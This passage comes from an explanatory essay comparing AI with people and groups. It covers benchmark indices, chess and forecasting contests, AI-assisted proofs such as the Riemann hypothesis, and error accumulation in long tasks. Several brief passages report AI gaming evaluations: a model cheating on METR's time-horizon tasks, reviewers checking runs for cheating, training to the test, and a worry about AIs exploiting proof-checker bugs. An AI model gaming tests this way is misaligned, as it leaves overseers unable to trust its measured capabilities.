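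Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns by applying principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variance. The second was much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest came from OpenAI.

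Epoch AI considered two explanations for why one component captures so much. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on all the benchmarks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in either world. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence.

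The difference matters for premise 6 because, in a deep world, a model that kept improving on tests would also improve at untested tasks. In a contingent world, developers would have to train each skill separately, and the model might stay weak at any they overlooked.

### Adding people to the scale

The index compares models only with one another. In the summer of 2026, researchers added people to its data as extra test-takers. They used nine groups, from average people to committees of experts, and found that these groups did not fit on a single scale.

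Some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for models. One benchmark, VPCT, consists of simple physics questions about pictures, and the three volunteers who tried it got almost everything right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models score high in science but low on visual puzzles.

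In Epoch AI's equation, a higher C means a higher score on every benchmark. The equation therefore can't describe a person who beats a model at the puzzles but loses to it at science, because each would need a higher C than the other. For their own one-number version, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. This makes the single scale fit better, but it also removes some of the tasks where people are ahead.

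The researchers then described each test-taker by four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted scores that the researchers had held back far better than a single number did. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
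|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software repair and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense | Below people, but only older models took these tests |

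If recent trends continue, the best models will match individual experts on the fluid intelligence axis by spring 2027 and top human performers by mid-2028. They will also surpass committees of experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027. These estimates predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The models lead in science, but the researchers concluded that this axis mostly measures recall across a wide field, which a model trained on a vast amount of text should be good at. On GPQA Diamond, people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. The gap was much wider on a test of hazardous chemistry, 43% against 81%. But every model on this axis since 2023 also scores above every human group, and hardly anyone would say that the 2023 models were better scientists than professional chemists.

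The data are also very sparse. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six scores per test-taker. The analysis produced a single set of axes only after the researchers assumed that a committee is at least as good as any of its members at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence but were about to overtake every human group on the agentic axis. Some of the human scores come from very few people. One computer science student, who did not especially like mathematics, provided the 40% score for skilled generalists on a hard mathematics benchmark.

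The committees are poor stand-ins for organised groups too. Several are majority votes among people recruited online. The most serious committee is the one for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Forty outstanding students and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, and together the teams solved 35%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 87% on the first three of the benchmark's four tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two figures are not directly comparable. The teams were also a very small part of humanity, and they would surely have solved more with a month to work.

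### What a point on the index means

A one-point difference on the index does not correspond to any fixed amount of intelligence. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because psychologists defined the scale that way. The index's units similarly depend on the choice of an S-shaped curve. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 88% to 95%. If the curve were replaced with a straight line, the first rise would count more than three times as much as the second. According to the essay, other curves can fit the scores just as well, so the data cannot show which units are right.

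Epoch AI agrees that a single value means nothing by itself, but says a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay's objection is convincing, because that equality comes from the assumed curve. The order of the models is much more reliable. Fable 5.2's score of 174, compared with GPT-5's 150, is good evidence that it does better on tests of this kind. It does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more intelligent, because the scale has no true zero. GPT-5's score was 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues originally used.

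The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. The index appeared to rise faster from 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. But researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks at the time, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where such models do best. The essay suggests that some of the acceleration may come from the change in tests.

AI tests leave out many things that people do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. An algebra paper is much easier to grade than an attempt to calm a frightened patient or settle a family quarrel. When Hong tried six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

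### Could humanity have a score?

Somebody would have to work out humanity's own score before a reading on the index could mean "as intelligent as all humanity". On most benchmarks, humanity as a whole would get nearly full marks, because people wrote the questions and already know the answers. The S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so no finite value of C fits a perfect score. A machine far more intelligent than humanity could only tie with it on such tests. Therefore, no reading above 174 would by itself show whether a machine was as intelligent as all humanity.

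Better evidence would come from problems whose answers nobody knows yet but people can check later. These include unsolved mathematical problems, forecasts of future events, and designs for drugs or engines that a laboratory can test. The machine should compete against the best organised groups available, and they should have similar tools and enough time. The problems should also cover most kinds of thinking that people do, and somebody other than the machine's developers should choose them in advance.

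Even if a machine came first on nearly all of these tests, that would show only that it beats the best human group on one problem at a time. A full comparison with humanity would also have to count how many problems the machine could handle at once on the chips its operator has. It is much easier to collect evidence that a machine can answer one question nobody has been able to answer. Mathematics is a good place to look, because experts have failed for generations to solve some problems and a computer can check a proposed proof.

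## Machines against groups of people in chess, forecasting and mathematics

A group can know more than any of its members, so a machine that beats the best individual might still lose to a good team. Contests between one thinker and many show how much a group gains from its size. Chess has the clearest results, forecasting is closer to ordinary decisions, and in mathematics the machine competes with a whole profession that has worked on some problems for more than a century.

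### Two champions against the crowd

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, began an online game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World played the move with the most votes each turn, even without a majority. Four players aged 14 to 19 recommended moves, and the voters then had 18 hours to discuss them and vote.

Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Much of the crowd's strength came from one of the four analysts, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She kept a tree of possible moves and replies and updated it with ideas from the discussion board, so people did not repeat each other's work. Much stronger players began sending her their analysis. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against the unanimous advice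 of the other three analysts.

Relying on one person also hurt the crowd. At move 54, another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move that would have drawn the game, but the voters followed Krush, whose move lost. Kasparov also had the unusual advantage of reading the crowd's discussion board. Many of the voters used chess programs, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players.

Magnus Carlsen played a larger crowd on Chess.com in 2025. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd cast 508,000 votes over six weeks, with advice from five coaches. The pieces on the back row started in random order, so memorised openings were of little use. The crowd drew after 32 moves by forcing the same position three times. Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin, according to Newser's *A Stunning Result in 'Magnus Carlsen vs.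 the World'*.

The crowd nearly lost much earlier. On move five, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and a sound move won by only 700 votes. On average about 16,000 people voted on each move, a ninth of those who had joined.

Some other crowds have lost. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, writes that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a crowd of his fellow Norwegians in 2014. A few games under different rules can't show whether larger crowds play better, but the tie shows that a crowd with good advisers and plenty of time can sometimes draw with the best player in the world, even though most of its members would lose to him easily.

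### Why a vote does not add up its members' depth

Voting helps when most people are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose there are two plausible moves, and each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will then choose it about 98% of the time. If the position is harder and each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. A vote can therefore reject a good move that only a few people see, as it did with Bacrot's queen move.

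Voting also can't make anyone see further ahead. If a trap takes twelve turns to work and every voter can see only eight turns ahead, all 143,000 of them will miss it.

People could look further ahead by dividing up the work, but they would gain less than their numbers suggest. Each turn offers about 30 legal moves, so the number of positions multiplies by about 30 for every turn a player looks ahead. If 143,000 people shared out the positions perfectly, they would see only three or four turns further than one of them could alone. Good players ignore most legal moves, and if only three moves at each turn deserve attention, the gain is nearly eleven turns. But somebody has to assign the positions and combine the results, much as Krush did with her tree, because a vote cannot do either.

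### Could a crowd beat a chess engine?

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 800 points, *d*/400 is 2, so E is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

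| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 600 | 97% |
| 800 | 99% |

Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had, according to FlowingData's *Magnus Carlsen chess match against the wisdom of crowds* (2025). Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, or engines, is rated about 3650 on engine ranking lists. With a gap of 768 points, Carlsen at his best could expect to score about one point in 100 games, perhaps by drawing two and losing the rest. The gap is approximate because engines and people don't play each other for these ratings.

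If a very well-organised crowd without computers played 200 rating points better than Carlsen ever has, Stockfish's expected score against it would still be 96%. The crowd might draw occasionally, especially with a day for each move, but it would have to improve by several hundred more points to have an even chance. Nothing in the games against Kasparov and Carlsen suggests that adding players improves a team's play that much.

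Another measure of the gap is how many pieces an engine can give up at the start and still win. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that a one-pawn handicap was once enough to put the best human players ahead again. Engines can now give top players the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. So in chess, one machine can almost certainly beat any group of unaided people, however large.

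### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

Chess has fixed rules and everyone can see the whole board, while forecasters have to decide which facts matter and can't look up the answer. Groups also have a greater advantage in forecasting than in chess, because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which people and language models estimate the probability of future events. According to Epoch AI, it has two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of events such as an election victory. The benchmark generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, for example whether a figure will be higher next month.

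ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench converts this score into an index from 0 to 100%, on which an uninformed guess earns 50% and perfect forecasts earn 100%. Those figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score.

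In the first round, in 2024, the researchers collected forecasts on 200 questions from the general public, language models and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters beat the best model by a margin that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The models have since passed the public. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that nearly every leading model with access to tools was already beating the public's median forecast. Another thought it unfair to the models to compare a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, but that is the right comparison for judging whether a machine can outthink a group.

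### Level with the best forecasters

By late 2025 at least one system had caught up with superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language-model system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same of several more systems, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models.

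The superforecasters' median still ranked first overall that month, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. But if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before under its own name. Market questions are a harder test of judgment than dataset questions, where looking up past figures helps a lot.

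The comparison's main weakness is that the people and the machines answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and ForecastBench adjusts the scores for how hard each question was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

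ForecastBench's human score on market questions also rests on little evidence. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, found that this score comes from only 57 questions yet counts as much as the score from 521 dataset questions. It also found that none of 527 forecasters reliably beat the market price they were given. An entrant could therefore do well on market questions by copying the price, which is the judgment of a crowd.

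A live contest avoids the problem of the frozen score. The forecasting site Metaculus asks a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of AI systems, or bots, the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average points per question relative to the professionals:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
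| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bot team in the table consists of the ten best bots. When Wilson combined all 274, the score fell to −12.08 because the weaker bots' forecasts diluted the stronger ones, as poor judges can in a good group of people.

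In forecasting, the best machines are about level with the best small teams of people, but have not clearly beaten them the way engines have in chess.

### How close anyone can come to perfect foresight

The economist and computer scientist Daniel Reeves suspects that people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case a better mind could not forecast much more accurately than they do. According to Astral Codex Ten, he co-wrote a 2010 study which found that prediction markets were only 3 to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting American football results and film takings. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that sport is an unusually bad test, because leagues use salary caps and draft rules to keep teams evenly matched so that viewers can't be sure who will win.

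Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight 100. Professional superforecasters score about 35, the best AI forecasters about 30, and the best human team between 40 and 50. He then makes three guesses about how high a machine could go:

- If its lead over the best people matched the lead of prediction markets over simple models in Reeves's study, it would reach 56.
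- If it beat the best human team by as much as that team beats ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65.
- If its lead were like that of chess engines over grandmasters, it would reach 85.

These scores sound more impressive than the forecasts they would produce. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen. A machine scoring 56 would on average give it 54%, and one scoring 85 would give it 62%. Alexander says that much of this is rough arithmetic, and the analogies are loose. But even his most generous guess leaves the machine far from certain, as one would expect in a world where small measurement errors grow, so it could win every forecasting contest against people and still often be wrong.

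In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came much sooner than either people or machines had predicted. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035. Anthropic's model Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%, although a mathematician working with Claude had already found one.

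### Two conjectures with counterexamples

Some of the problems that AI solved in 2026 had been open for 80 years or more. One was the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, with neighbours one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. A larger grid can do better with a spacing of a fifth of a unit, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so a point well inside it has twelve others exactly one unit away instead of four. Finer grids do better still, but the gains come very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids.

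In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. People had also posed the question and supplied the grids that any new arrangement had to beat.

The second problem, the Jacobian conjecture, concerns formulas that move every point in space to a new position. In two dimensions, for example, one such formula moves (x, y) to (x + y², y). It leaves areas unchanged, and another formula, (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture held that if a formula is built from polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication, and changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial formula must undo it.

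By July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which also disproves it in all higher dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to verify. Anyone can calculate the volume factor and confirm that the rule sends two different points to the same place, which means the rule can't be reversed. Tao also thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. The result is therefore better evidence of good thinking than of fast thinking, whereas a chess engine's victory depends heavily on how many positions it can examine.

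### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

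That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work in 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. They may not amount to 440 years of a mathematician's thinking, since nobody knows how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's, or whether so many agents count as one mind. But an operator can put more hours of work into a single question in less than four days than any mathematics department could.

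How much the agents discovered for themselves is in dispute. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to the blog Computational Complexity, their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it, and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

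The dispute matters here because choosing a promising method can be the hardest part of a proof. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method and the agents completed the proof very quickly, whereas on OpenAI's account the agents did much more. The proof's correctness is not in doubt either way, because OpenAI wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result on November 20. Their heavily AI-assisted proof shows that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. This is stronger because OpenAI's version allowed smooth forces, and zero force is one of them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, reported that Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had done the same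 for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge also had news that day about the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula gets within about 38,000 of that total. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at that size is no more than about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies for every larger number. Formally, the hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function's important zeros, the points where it equals zero, all lie in a narrow strip, and Riemann thought that they all lie on the line down the middle.

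The proof came at the end of a rapid series of results. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on the hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. The model failed to prove it but raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, using methods that mathematicians had developed over decades. Anthropic did not expect those methods to lead to a full proof. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker statement, that the zeros keep a fixed distance from the edges of the strip.

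According to Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, people played a large part in the work. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6. Alpöge says he thought of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right equivalent of that setting. The argument is based on one by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar hypothesis for a system in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts how many times a root repeats, which has no obvious counterpart in whole numbers. Claude suggested using a very long chain of theta lifts, a known operation, to get the same effect. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

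Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and only he can say who contributed what. By his account, the winner was a team of one expert and one machine, and the machine did most of the last and hardest part. The team also relied on a century and a half of other people's work, as any mathematician would have.

### Checking 17 million lines

Others can check the proof itself, because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people have written. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that a written version took up more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, a mathematician would need about 21 working years to read it.

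A computer needed much less. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on four grounds:

1. Experts had already checked that the Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
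2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly that hypothesis, and not some easier statement with the same name.
4. Several independent programs accepted every step.

The last point needed care because checking programs can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving what it had been asked to prove, though Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless someone told it to. He had just written a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it also accepted Alpöge's proof.

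Some philosophers think a proof like this misses the point of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. This reasonably describes what mathematicians value, which 17 million lines of code don't yet provide. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal. Human experts have already unpacked the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta reported.

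But the objection does little to weaken the claim that machines can outthink people. People should expect to find the reasoning of a God in a box hard to follow, because its mind would be much better than theirs. They would still need some way to know that its answers are right, and most questions have no checker like Lean.

### Problems still open

Machines have not solved every major problem in mathematics. In late November 2026, Yam News reported that several of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still open, including P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI had published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures.

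*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes a different kind of limit. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point leads to another solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions in fractions. All of this curve's fractional solutions come from the first one, so mathematicians say it has rank 1. A curve of rank 32 has 32 independent starting solutions.

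Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so AI extended a human method without replacing it. Still, AI helped considerably, since people using the same technique had needed 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29. The searches did not settle whether ranks have any limit.

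Open problems also don't prove that machines are weak, since people haven't solved them either. They are more useful as a check against counting only successes. A laboratory can try its model on hundreds of famous problems and announce the few it solves, which may happen to suit machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that it was reasonable to doubt earlier results for this reason. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because, years in advance, people had named it more often than any other problem as the one whose solution by AI would be a warning. This is a good answer to the charge that laboratories pick easy targets, but it covers only one problem.

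### What a win over a whole profession proves

Mathematicians have never worked on the Riemann hypothesis as one organised team. Most have never worked on it at all, and those who did could not give it 880,000 hours in a week. So the machines beat the best effort people had made, which may be well short of the best they could have made. But people had a 167-year head start and access to the same literature. On the questions that machines answered first, it is hard to see how the human opposition could have been stronger in practice.

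A machine's lead also seems to depend on how easily someone can check its answers. A chess game has a clear result, and Lean can check a proof within hours. Developers can use such results to train a model and discard its mistakes. Machines only match a team of ten people at forecasting, where answers take weeks or months to check and luck affects each result. Many questions that matter more, such as how to run a school system or end a war, have no agreed test, and these contests are not good evidence of how well a machine would answer them.

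A machine can be compared with the best person, the best organised group or all of humanity, and these results support the claim that it can beat the best organised group. Machines have now done this on particular questions that people can check, sometimes with a person's help. De Toffoli and Duede mention that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to other long-open questions in October, which adds to these successes, but only within mathematics. None of these contests tests a machine against all of humanity, because the rest of humanity was doing other work, such as treating patients, arguing court cases, repairing power lines and teaching several hundred million children during the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes.

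## Experiments on error and endurance in long tasks

OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and a computer could then check every step. The case for a God in a box assumes more generally that machines do not tire (premise 3) and make fewer errors than people (premise 4). But a tireless machine can still make mistakes, and even rare mistakes matter in a task with thousands of steps.

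### How people tire

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment on how well people can keep watch, prompted by wartime radar operators missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. The task needed hardly any thought, but they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Most of the decline came within the first hour.

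Sleep loss also affects attention more than reasoning. In 2010 Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. On tests of simple attention, they did worse by 0.78 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to about the 22nd percentile. Their accuracy in reasoning fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A tired doctor is therefore more likely to overlook a symptom, but may still reason well about the ones they notice.

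The evidence on long shifts is mixed. In a 2004 trial by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors when their schedule included shifts of at least 24 hours than when it did not. A larger trial by Landrigan's group in 2020 found about 50% more errors on the schedule without long shifts, but doctors on that schedule each had more patients, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

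Bostrom noted, in a list that AI Impacts reprints, that brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors do not. This is true of the hardware, since a processor multiplies two numbers as accurately after a year of work as at the start. A simple program with a camera would also do very well on Mackworth's vigilance test. But a language model can give a wrong answer even when every multiplication is correct, because its parameters may lead to one. It also works from a text that grows during the task, and a longer text can make the next step harder.

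### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance halves about every 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps for the chance to halve |
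|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The same arithmetic applies to people. An accountant who got one entry in a hundred wrong and never checked the work would hardly ever produce correct annual accounts. People finish long projects because they notice most of their mistakes and fix them.

Correcting errors can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. If the agent checks each step and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its error rate falls from 1% to about 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. It could instead do each step three times and take the majority answer. If its errors are independent, two attempts rarely fail on the same step, and the chance rises to 97%. But if half of its errors come from a misunderstanding that affects all three attempts, voting cannot remove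 those, and the chance rises only to about 60%.

Another method is to check only the finished work and start again if it is wrong. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. This is one reason a proof checker helps so much. Starting again is no use when a mistake does lasting damage, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

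### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how AI performance changes with the length of a task. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) later enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the measurement has four steps:

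1. Skilled contractors do most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve of the agent's success rate against the human time, and reads off the task lengths at which success is 50% and 80%.

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can keep working. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR means tasks such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

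Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed weeks earlier that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours.

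At that point METR was running out of tasks, since only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or longer. METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

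The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's. METR's average also excludes failed human attempts. Accounting for them raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, so the standard method somewhat overstates human performance.

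The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore increase its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

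### Ord's half-life

A 50% success rate is too low for most work. The philosopher Toby Ord looked for a rule that would give the horizon at other rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls with length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate *p* is

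T = T₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

This puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon at a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon at a seven-hundredth. An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than two minutes.

Ord argued that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve and was simpler. It would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to produce two days' work. If each day's work succeeds half the time, both days' work succeeds only a quarter of the time. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

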